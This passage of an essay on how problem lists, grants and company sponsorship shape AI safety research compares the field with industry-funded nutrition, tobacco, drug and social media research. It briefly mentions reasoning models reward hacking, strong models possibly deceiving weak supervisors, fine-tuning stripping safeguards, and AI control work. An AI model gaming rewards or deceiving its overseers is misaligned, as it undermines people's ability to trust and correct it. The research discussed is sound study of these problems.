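| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two months after submissions closed for the first of the 2023 conferences, so 2024 was the first year in which researchers could have tried ChatGPT before planning a project for every conference.

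Other counts look very different because they define safety differently. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles came out between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count has only 215 papers for 2019 to 2023. ETO covers many more publications, and its broad definition of safety includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness, which the conference count puts in a separate class. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%.

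ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition because the field has no authoritative journal or agreed category. A sponsor can therefore easily choose a count that makes its programme look successful.

ETO's figures also weaken ChatGPT as an explanation. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that broadly defined safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. But AI research as a whole was also growing, and safety still made up only about 2% of it.

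### What became of the 2016 problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) acknowledged that safe exploration and distributional shift (conditions that differ from a system's training) already had sizable literatures. Researchers had done much less on side effects and reward hacking, and somewhat less on scalable oversight, which means supervising a system when feedback is hard to get. If the paper's list of problems changed what people studied, the change should be easiest to see where there was little earlier work.

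The history of side effects fits the list best. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent for the changes it makes to its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

score = task reward − λ × change caused by the agent

Here λ sets the penalty per unit of change. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box, loses 1 point if it takes a detour around a vase, and causes a change of 5 if it goes straight and breaks the vase. With λ = 1, it scores 9 for the detour and 5 for the direct route, so it takes the detour. But change is hard to measure. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan could count as constant or constantly changing, depending on the measure.

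In 2017, DeepMind researchers built small simulated worlds for testing such ideas, and a run of papers on side effects followed. One of the later papers, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), thanks Alexander Turner, among others, for comments. Turner was also publishing on side effects, so the list may have given a small circle of safety researchers a shared problem without bringing in many outsiders.

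Research on side effects then declined. The LessWrong post sorts safety papers into 17 categories, and side effects is not one of them. The most likely reason for the decline is that researchers turned from simulated robots to language models, which at first only produced text and couldn't damage their surroundings. AI agents can now delete files and send emails, so the problem matters again, although researchers may study it under another name.

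Reward hacking took longer to become a common research topic. In 2022, John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, worked with Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton to measure what happens when a model is trained too hard against an imperfect reward. The topic became urgent once companies began training reasoning models by rewarding them for correct answers and working code, because those models found ways to get the reward without doing the task properly. By 2026, Google was measuring the problem in its own training runs, and several funders had put it on their lists. This attention came eight to ten years after *Concrete Problems*, so the new training methods explain its timing better than the 2016 list does.

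Scalable oversight is the only one of the five problems from 2016 that keeps its name as a category in the LessWrong post, where it has 164 papers, but the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016, the problem was that the cleaning robot couldn't keep asking people whether they had lost something, because that took too much of their time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cites the 2016 list for the idea, but describes the goal as helping people train AI systems that are more capable than the people training them. More human time would solve the robot's problem, but it might not help a person judge work they can't understand.

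Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who helped write the list, also developed this topic themselves, working with Geoffrey Irving on the 2018 proposal to supervise AI through debate. As with Hilbert, the list's influence is hard to separate from that of its writers' own research.

Safe exploration and distributional shift remained active topics, mostly outside the community that calls its work AI safety. ETO lists out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, among the notable clusters in its broad count. Much of this research was under way before *Concrete Problems* was published in 2016, and companies that build robots or medical software need it regardless of that paper.

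Counting citations can't settle how much the list has influenced research. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and summarises its five problems as background, but that doesn't show that the list led anyone to choose a project. As a field grows, its best-known papers also collect more citations, even if nobody is still working on the problems they describe. Citations can miss influence too, because a student who gets a question from an adviser may never learn that it came from a list.

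### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, partnered with Eric Schmidt to offer outside researchers $10 million, along with a list of research topics. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy but gives no source.

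OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI especially wanted work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, and also mentioned topics such as honesty and adversarial robustness. It did not require experience in alignment and said it was looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time.

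OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?* set light terms, asking grantees for a short email every quarter and expecting them to make their results public. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, requires its approval before grantees publish. OpenAI also promised its grantees a Slack workspace shared with its researchers and planned to hold office hours. It preferred to pay students' computing money directly to them, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

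Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later posted the results. OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 applications and awarded about $9.9 million. Roughly half of the funded projects involved weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) on the day the programme opened, so nobody outside the company could have been working on the problem under that name before then.

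This may be weaker evidence that OpenAI redirected research than it seems, because researchers had long studied much the same thing under the name "weak supervision", which means training a model on cheap, unreliable labels. Hunter Lang and David Sontag of MIT had already published on weak supervision before the call. They then wrote a paper with a colleague at Northwestern in which they credit a grant from the programme.

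*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of sorting documents by whether they express a positive or negative opinion. One rule labels every document containing "incredible" as positive, and another labels every document containing "horrible" as negative. The rules make mistakes and skip most documents, yet a strong model trained on their labels can outperform them, even on documents that contain neither word.

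Older theory could not explain this. If the rules mislabelled 20% of the documents they covered, one earlier result guaranteed only that the trained model would mislabel no more than 64% of those documents. Lang and colleagues proved a better bound for when the mislabelled documents have many correctly labelled neighbours. A model that gives similar documents the same label can't copy the rules' mistakes without also mislabelling many of those neighbours, which would raise its training error.

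A result like this is useful to people who want to supervise advanced AI, and OpenAI may well have drawn the researchers behind it closer to alignment. But they could use mathematics they already knew, so the shift in their research was small, like most of the shifts Myers found among NIH applicants.

Other grantees' papers suggest that the money often supported work already in progress. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which credits the programme, came out in March, the month after applications closed on 18 February (Aschenbrenner, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, 2023). Even if OpenAI replied at once, the grantees could hardly have started and finished the project in that time. The grant almost certainly didn't prompt the research, though it may have paid for the later stages or freed other money.

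*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) credits the programme with supporting two Princeton researchers, Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda. The paper deals partly with how fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, before the call, Qi had led a study of the same problem, and he and Panda had co-written a paper on using images to get past safeguards.

One contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant from OpenAI. Governance was not among the topics OpenAI named, so the grant seems to have allowed work on other topics. It also helped support someone writing a list of problems for others to work on.

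These papers are a small and uneven sample of what 50 projects produced. The call may have most affected students who were new to alignment and published later, or the field's reputation among the roughly 2,650 unsuccessful applicants.

The grants can explain only a little of the growth in safety papers at the three conferences. ICLR and ICML closed their 2024 submissions before the grant deadline, so only NeurIPS could have accepted research prompted by the grants that year. In 2025, the three conferences accepted 643 more safety papers than in 2023, and the 50 funded projects could have produced only a small fraction of that increase.

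### After the team broke up

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, soon after the awards, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) says a New Yorker investigation later reported that OpenAI had closed both this team and another that worked on readiness for advanced AI. Some of the team's own research continued for a time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an OpenAI paper from June, thanks another manager, David Farhi, for supporting the work after Leike and Sutskever left.

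OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond its first year if it went well. It announced a new fellowship for outside safety researchers in April 2026, nearly two years after the team's leaders left, a long wait for a doctoral student whose stipend has ended.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization continued after the OpenAI team disbanded. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), from Beijing Jiaotong University, describes itself as a follow-up to OpenAI's work. It came out that February, before OpenAI could have paid anyone. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which examines whether a strong model might deceive the weak one supervising it, credits two Chinese public programmes for funding. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) introduced another method in October 2025 and cited a long series of earlier follow-ups.

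Researchers who received no OpenAI money took up the company's question, probably because the paper gave them an experiment they could copy with small open-weight models, a clear score to improve, and the prestige of OpenAI's name. ETO's *AI safety* ranks two Chinese institutions, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, second and third by number of safety articles between 2019 and 2024, behind Carnegie Mellon. An American company's paper can influence researchers in China much more easily than its grants can.

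Weak-to-strong generalization has remained a fairly small topic, at least among researchers who focus on safety. A 2025 catalogue of technical safety research lists only four papers on it and estimates that two to 20 people work on it full time. The catalogue lists 44 papers on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that OpenAI had not named in its call.

### Interpretability and Neel Nanda's list

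Interpretability is the largest category in the LessWrong post's count, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. It overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, shortly after Neel Nanda published his 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability. This initially looks like the strongest evidence that a problem list changed a field.

Nanda's list came out in late December 2022, about four weeks after ChatGPT, the event that did most to interest researchers in language models. Any comparison of interpretability research before and after the list would therefore also reflect ChatGPT's effect. The post's category also includes interpretability research that has little to do with Nanda's problems.

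Foundation money was already supporting academic work on alignment in 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended that April. The interpretability grantees included David Bau at Northeastern, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Ganguli was therefore not new to alignment when he won an Alignment Project grant with Eva Silverstein four years later, although he is known mainly for his work on other subjects.

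Little is known about who took up the 200 problems. The acknowledgements of later papers show that Nanda also influenced research as a mentor for MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which MATS partly supported, credits him with suggesting the original idea. He also proposed the initial idea for *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), another MATS project, and advised on its goals throughout.

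Both papers study sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, with only a few active at once. This method became popular after Anthropic and an independent group each published promising results in autumn 2023, almost a year after Nanda's list. The list had included problems about how models pack several concepts into one neuron, the difficulty sparse autoencoders are meant to overcome. It may have prepared people to see why the new method mattered, but they seem to have taken up this work because of the method itself.

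Nanda was also the main senior researcher on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods at detecting concepts inside a model. His team at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. A mentor can redirect students within weeks of such a result, while a published list still contains the problems that seemed promising when it was written.

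These three papers all involve Nanda, so they can't show what share of the field he influenced. The effect of his list is hard to isolate, because its readers could also take his courses, use the software he wrote, join his MATS group, and apply for a job on his team.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 list by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, appeared two years after the growth began, so it can't have started that growth. Its contributors include Nanda and Bau. The list may be more a product of the field's success than a cause, because a field needs enough researchers to find the problems before anyone can write a long list of them.

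### The growth came mostly from outsiders

Dedicated safety organisations have grown far more slowly than the number of safety papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 300 full-time workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over that period, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744, about 15 times as many. Hiring by these organisations could explain only a small part of that rise unless each employee became far more productive.

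The acknowledgements show the same pattern. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to one of the safety organisations or funders that the LessWrong post tracks. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were, or 16%. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers over the whole period, about 5% of the total and more than any other philanthropic funder. The post's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of links to organisations, which would not change these results much.

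Sponsors paid for few of these papers, but their lists of open problems could still have influenced the rest, because researchers don't have to acknowledge a list. The open-weight models that companies released probably had more influence. The Princeton group ran its experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma, which Meta and Google had released for anyone to download. It said these models' safeguards were the closest available to those of leading commercial models. Before such models existed, a university lab could hardly study what fine-tuning does to a modern chatbot's safeguards.

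Mentoring has a large influence on research relative to its budget. MATS, a mentoring programme, ranks first in the LessWrong post's list of organisations, with 48 papers for which it was the main organisation, ahead of Google DeepMind with 42. When the count includes every paper with an affiliated co-author, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Companies often contribute staff time to research that outsiders lead, and the staff bring their own ideas about which questions are worth studying.

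Some topics that safety organisations consider important produce few conference papers. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, has only nine papers in the conference count. The 2025 catalogue lists 22 papers on control, with staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. Researchers in this area publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts, which the conference count leaves out. Even so, the difference suggests that company interest alone isn't enough to bring a topic into mainstream academic research.

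### What grantmakers say about their own effect

Grantmakers often believe they have made a large difference. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, counts MATS among its main successes. It first funded MATS in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when the programme was a side project by students connected with Stanford. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year with about 100 fellows each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

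Outsiders can check that the grant was early and that the programme grew, but the 80% figure doesn't show how many alumni would have worked in safety anyway. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so those who get in are probably talented and already keen. If, to take an invented number, 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in safety, MATS would have changed the careers of about 20% of its alumni rather than 80%, which would still be an excellent return on $250,000.

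Staff at Coefficient Giving also argue that they do more than judge proposals. They write calls for particular projects, suggest research topics to promising people, and encourage applicants to be more ambitious. If so, even a perfect comparison of funded and rejected applicants would miss some of their effect, because the rejected applicants may have entered the field in response to the same call. But grantmakers remember small grants that grew into important organisations more readily than those that led nowhere, and they say some of their best examples are too sensitive to publish.

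Grantmakers say they have turned down or delayed good AI safety proposals simply because they had too few staff to assess them. These cases could help researchers measure the effect of grants. If staffing limits determined which proposals got attention, the neglected ones should closely resemble the funded ones. Someone with access to a foundation's files could follow both groups and see how many of the neglected projects went ahead without its money.

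### A fair test

A fair test of a problem list would compare the topics on it with similar topics that it left out. Each listed topic needs a match that had about the same number of papers, was growing at about the same rate, and relied equally on open-weight models. Suppose the comparison gave these results, which are invented:

| | Papers a year before the list | Papers a year after the list | Change |
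|---|---|---|---|
| Average listed topic | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Average similar unlisted topic | 10 | 22 | +12 |

The listed topic tripled, and its sponsor might claim credit for all 20 extra papers. But the unlisted topic gained 12 without any help, so the estimated effect of the list is

(30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8 papers a year

Even this figure could overstate the list's effect. Suppose both topics would have reached 26 papers without the list, but because of it, researchers wrote four papers on the listed topic instead of the unlisted one. The counts would match those in the table, and the calculation would give an effect of eight papers, although the listed topic gained only four and the field as a whole gained none. Detecting this requires tracking individual researchers and recording whether each came from another safety topic or from outside the field.

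Relabelled papers are another problem, because a language model that reads only titles and abstracts, as in the LessWrong post, will count a paper as safety research if its author has added the right phrases. The test could instead compare the paper's methods and experiments with those in the researcher's earlier papers, much as the National Cancer Institute compared grant applications.

Like prize committees, the people who write lists may pick topics they expect to grow. Matching on past growth can't fully rule this out. Matching also can't separate the effect of the Superalignment call from that of the paper on weak-to-strong generalization, because OpenAI released them on the same day.

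Sponsors could avoid most of these difficulties by choosing at random which questions to publish first. A company with 40 good questions could publish 20 this year and the other 20 two years later. Any difference in how many papers the two groups attract in the meantime would be due to publication or to chance. The delay would be harmful if the questions are urgent, and 40 topics with a handful of papers each might be too few to reveal a small effect. Counting preprints instead of conference papers would give larger numbers.

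Sponsors already have most of the data they need to measure the effect of their grants. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams and funded 60, leaving 41 unfunded teams that its reviewers thought promising enough to help. OpenAI received about 2,700 applications for its Fast Grants, and some of the rejected applicants must have come close to winning. Either funder could give its scores to independent researchers, who would compare what applicants just above and just below the cutoff published over the next few years. If the rejected applicants did much the same research with other money, the grants changed little.

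## How has company sponsorship shaped research agendas in other fields?

Tobacco, food and drug companies paid for university research long before AI companies did, so there is much more evidence about how their money affected what academics studied. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed this evidence in 2018, and the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their review. They searched three medical databases, up to September 2017, for studies in any field of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. They included 36 studies, leaving out those that dealt only with later stages of research, such as how sponsored scientists report their results.

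Nineteen studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour questions about products, processes and activities they can sell. Food companies, for example, typically fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, instead of studies of people's whole diets. Seven studies analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries and found that companies promoted research that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. Another ten studies asked researchers about industry funding. Researchers disagreed about how much say companies should have, and their opinions tended to vary with whether they accepted company money.

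Companies pay for research on their own products, as one would expect. The 19 topic studies each looked at a single point in time, so they can't show what researchers would have studied without the money. If a company persuades a public health researcher to take up its question, she probably has to drop another one, but if it pays for an extra researcher, the field may not lose any other research.

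### Exercise and sugary drinks

Fabbri also led three studies of nutrition research, which show how hard it is to measure a sponsor's influence. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) examined 213 trials of dietary treatments for obesity. A third of the industry-funded trials dealt with dietary behaviours, compared with two-thirds of the others. But trials with every kind of funder neglected the effects of food processing, so company money can't fully explain that gap.

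In a second paper with the same main title, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017) looked at 121 studies that followed people's eating habits and weight over time. They found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest. However, only about ten disclosed food industry funding, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

Because so few papers disclosed industry funding, the third study started from the companies instead of the papers, according to Cambridge University Press' *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*. Of ten large food companies, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars listed their projects in enough detail. The researchers traced 204 papers to 37 projects. Physical activity was a topic of 83 papers (41%), while only 22 (11%) considered highly processed food and four considered overall dietary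 patterns.

Mars and Coca-Cola supported quite different research. All but one of the 24 Mars papers were about nutrients, such as the flavanols in cocoa. Of the 180 Coca-Cola papers, 82 (46%) dealt with physical activity. Both companies apparently funded research on questions that suited their products.

The study had no comparison group of unsponsored papers, though. Coca-Cola may have chosen exercise scientists who would have published on exercise anyway. The researchers also had to guess which papers came from which project, and 63 of the 204 papers disclosed no funding source.

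### Real research that distracts

O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) argue in *Industrial Distraction* that sound research can mislead people by drawing their attention to another cause of the same harm. Exercise is good for people, and Coca-Cola's studies of it may have been sound, but they could still have misled people in this way.

They compare this to sneezing. Sneezing should make you suspect a cold, but learning that the pollen count is high should make you less confident, because pollen could explain the sneezing. Similarly, someone who knows that obesity is common and reads strong evidence that inactivity causes it may reasonably blame sugary drinks a little less. This reader has made no mistake, but a company chose which research to pay for and publicise, and equally good studies of sugary drinks might have changed the reader's mind in the other direction.

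For decades, tobacco companies promoted research on other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, air pollution and early marriage. Asbestos does cause lung disease, so the research was worth doing, but it also helped the companies argue that cigarettes were not to blame.

Five tobacco companies later funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Lisa Bero, who worked with Fabbri on the 2018 review, describes its projects in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). The peer-reviewed projects covered questions such as whether carpet fumes were harmful or whether office plants improved the air, and none focused on second-hand smoke. The center did fund studies of second-hand smoke, but without peer review, and the results appeared in court cases instead of scientific journals.

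Bero sees a similar pattern in research on gambling. Studies funded by the gambling industry tend to emphasise the psychology or genes of people who become addicted, rather than how companies design their games.

### How a field can shift although nobody lies

In the late 1970s, heart specialists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies influenced the outcome.

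Bernard Lown's group at Harvard tested whether patients taking drugs for irregular heartbeats survived, which took years. Drug companies funded Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, a test that took days or weeks. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and gained influence in the profession. His measure gradually became standard, even among researchers who took no industry money.

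In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same method before the companies funded him, so they didn't need to corrupt him. In what Holman and Bruner call industrial selection, a sponsor looks for researchers whose honest approach already suits its interests, then helps them do more research.

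They tested the idea with a computer model of 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 50% for no treatment, but the researchers use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. A company funds the researchers whose methods favor the drug by more than a set margin, which lets them run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone already in the field. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

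Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the right answer. When everyone used the same method, the funding had no such effect, because the company could not select researchers by their method.

A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how the shift happens. Suppose 60 labs study a drug, and half of all patients do well without it. Twelve quick labs measure heartbeats and honestly report that 56% of patients do well on the drug. The other 48 labs, which are slow, measure survival and report 44%, which is the correct figure. Each lab would publish five papers per generation, but company money doubles this to ten for the quick labs. New labs then replace all the old ones and adopt each method in proportion to the number of papers published using it.

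| Generation | Quick labs | Slow labs | Papers from quick labs | Papers from slow labs | Average success reported for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 120 | 240 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 300 | 150 | 52.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 53.6% |
| 5 | 48 | 12 | 480 | 60 | 54.7% |

In the first generation, quick labs publish a third of the papers, so a third of the next generation's labs use their method. By the third generation, the average paper makes a harmful drug look better than no treatment. Without the company's money, there would still be 12 quick labs and the average would still be 46.4%. The same would happen with topics. If the 12 labs studied exercise and the other 48 studied sugar, exercise would come to dominate the field even if every paper were correct.

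The example is harsher than real life because it assumes that no lab changes its method and nobody runs a decisive trial. Cardiologists eventually ran one, and many of the company-funded researchers helped lead it. Students also don't simply copy whoever publishes most. But Cailin O'Connor's explanation of why cautious research groups multiply relies on a similar kind of inheritance, and universities tend to reward productive labs with more students.

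### Social media research

Social media is the closest case to AI, because the companies control the data as well as much of the funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this control can affect research. A company can keep unwelcome internal findings secret and publish the favourable ones. It can design studies that are unlikely to detect harm, such as ones that ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks when the damage may have built up over years. It can also fund sympathetic academics, or give them data that it refuses to others.

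For much of the 2010s, outside researchers could collect what people posted on many platforms, but they learned little about what the platforms showed people or how their algorithms chose it. As a result, they studied users more than platforms.

Company support often encouraged the same focus. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Nudges may well be useful, but they treat misinformation mainly as a problem with users' behaviour.

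In a more recent collaboration, Meta agreed to give four research teams data about teenage users, but the teams can't ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams can't check that finding, although they can study how long teenagers spend on the platform.

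In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tested whether company ties are associated with particular research topics. They examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They then sorted the papers into five topics based on the sources each paper cited.

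About half the papers on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis had ties to the companies, as expected if the companies had no effect on topics. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how the platforms work. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on how the platforms work, although the misinformation papers received only half as many citations each.

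This pattern is consistent with distraction, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show what caused it. The companies may have changed researchers' priorities, or they may have supported people who already cared about misinformation. The public was also worried about misinformation, which may have influenced what researchers studied. A company trying to steer academics away from its worst problems would presumably have started with teenagers' mental health, where the study found nothing unusual.

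Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. This concentration would fit industrial selection, though companies may also just prefer to work with prominent researchers.

### Reasons to doubt that sponsors have this much influence

Historians still disagree about one of the best-known cases, the sugar industry's payments to Harvard nutrition scientists in the 1960s. Critics later accused the industry of shifting the blame for heart disease from sugar to fat. Johns and Oppenheimer rejected this account in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), writing, "There was no 'smoking gun'" (quoted in CUNY School of Public Health, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat*, 2018).

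Johns and Oppenheimer argue that the sugar industry funded mainstream scientists doing good work. Egg and dairy groups were meanwhile paying for research on the dangers of sugar, so rival sponsors were pushing research in opposite directions. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied that Johns and Oppenheimer had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

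An essay in Zócalo Public Square accepts that the Harvard scientists may have been sincere, but argues that paying people who already blamed fat was itself industrial selection. This is possible but hard to test, because we would expect to find honest scientists with unchanged opinions whether selection worked or the money made no difference. To tell which, historians would need to know whether the funded scientists published more, or trained more students, than they would have without the sugar industry's money.

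Bennett Holman, who helped develop the theory of industrial selection, has since criticised his own field for looking mostly at scandals. In *What, Me Worry?* (2021), he compares research by philosophers of science, who mostly consider industry funding harmful, with research by economists and business scholars, who mostly consider it beneficial. He found that two review articles, one from each side, each cited more than 100 sources but had none in common.

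According to Holman, philosophers usually start with a case where something went wrong, and they concentrate on industries whose products governments regulate. They rarely study cases where a company profits from getting the science right. Oil companies, for example, have funded a lot of research that they use to find oil, and inaccurate geology would cost them money. Drug companies have a similar interest in accurate results early in drug discovery.

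Economists and business scholars find that academics who work with companies tend to publish more and, in some studies, in better journals. These gains seem to disappear once company collaborations make up more than 30–40% of an academic's projects. Researchers with industry funding are also twice as likely to refuse requests to share their data, methods or materials. But companies may broaden what academics study. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a finding by Gulbrandsen and Smeby that industry funding lets academics pursue more novel and interesting topics.

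But paper counts don't measure whether the topics were the right ones. A scientist who published twice as many studies of carpet fumes would look like a success by this measure. Researchers who are already productive may also be more likely to attract company money.

Among studies that look directly at research topics, some found academic agendas shifting towards companies' needs and others found no significant shift, according to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues, 2021). Nearly all of these studies relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

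Testoni and colleagues analysed 95,415 papers from leading biomedical journals. Cancer accounted for 15% of the most common terms, while the germs and carriers behind recent epidemics accounted for only 1%. Large drug companies were among the organisations that most often published with universities. The researchers conclude that these companies help set the agenda, but the evidence is weak. Cancer kills many people in rich countries, so public funders would probably have favoured it anyway.

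Biased topics and biased results don't always go together. Akl and Khamis (2019), in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, cite a review in which drug and device trials with company sponsors were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. This tendency for sponsored studies to reach results that favour the sponsor is called the funding effect. In nutrition, where the choice of topics suits sponsors well, a similar review found no statistically significant effect of sponsorship on conclusions.

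The food industry's share of nutrition research also seems fairly small, and it is much smaller than industry's share of AI research. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that 13.4% of the articles in leading nutrition journals in 2018 disclosed food industry involvement. Even if undisclosed funding doubled that figure, most of the articles would still have had no company sponsor.

Most of what we know about companies' intentions comes from industries that ended up in court. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* notes that researchers can trace the tobacco companies' methods only because millions of pages of their documents became public. For the alcohol industry, researchers have relied more on opinion. Scientists quoted in *Alcohol industry involvement in science* suspect that companies fund research only on certain questions, but also note a surprising lack of quantitative studies.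 Reviews based on this evidence could exaggerate how often sponsors distort research, because a company that behaved well is less likely to have its files examined. They could also miss companies that were never caught.

### What carries over to AI safety

Unlike Coca-Cola when it funded exercise research, a company that publishes a list of AI safety problems is asking outsiders to study the dangers of its own product. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers researchers credits to study how people might strip the safeguards from open-weight models like its own. AI companies can also profit from some of the findings, as oil companies profit from accurate geology, because few customers want an AI agent that might delete their files.

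This difference is less reassuring than it first appears. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a committee whose official purpose was to support research on the health effects of tobacco. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls the committee a propaganda machine that mainly looked for research contradicting the evidence that smoking kills. The companies' own scientists had already linked smoking to disease.

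AI developers are more open than that, since several warn the public about the risks of their own systems. But a sponsor can sincerely want research on some dangers, such as misuse by criminals, and avoid research on others, such as its own decisions about when to release a model.

Like social media companies, AI companies control a lot of the data. But outsiders can run some of their own experiments on open-weight models, whereas they can't download Facebook's recommendation system.

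Industrial selection may be the pattern that applies best to AI safety. It requires researchers to disagree about methods, as many in AI safety do. It also works faster when newcomers arrive quickly, and many people now learn their methods from a mentor during a fellowship of a few months. Free fine-tuning credits help labs that already fine-tune models to publish more, as drug company money helped Morganroth to do. This benefits the field if fine-tuning is the right way to study the problem.

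The heart specialists could eventually settle their disagreement by counting deaths. AI safety researchers also rely on quick substitute measures, such as how much of the performance gap a model recovers in a weak-to-strong experiment, but they can't yet check these measures on systems more capable than any that exist. If sponsors favour a misleading measure, the field may therefore take much longer to find out.

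## Does the AI safety agenda follow its funders?

Critics were comparing technology companies with tobacco companies when AI safety was still a small field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) ask readers to imagine 10,000 health researchers at a conference on the effects of smoking, where tobacco companies have paid for the event and also fund the research of many speakers. Public health researchers would not accept this today, but the Abdallas say machine learning researchers accept the equivalent every year.

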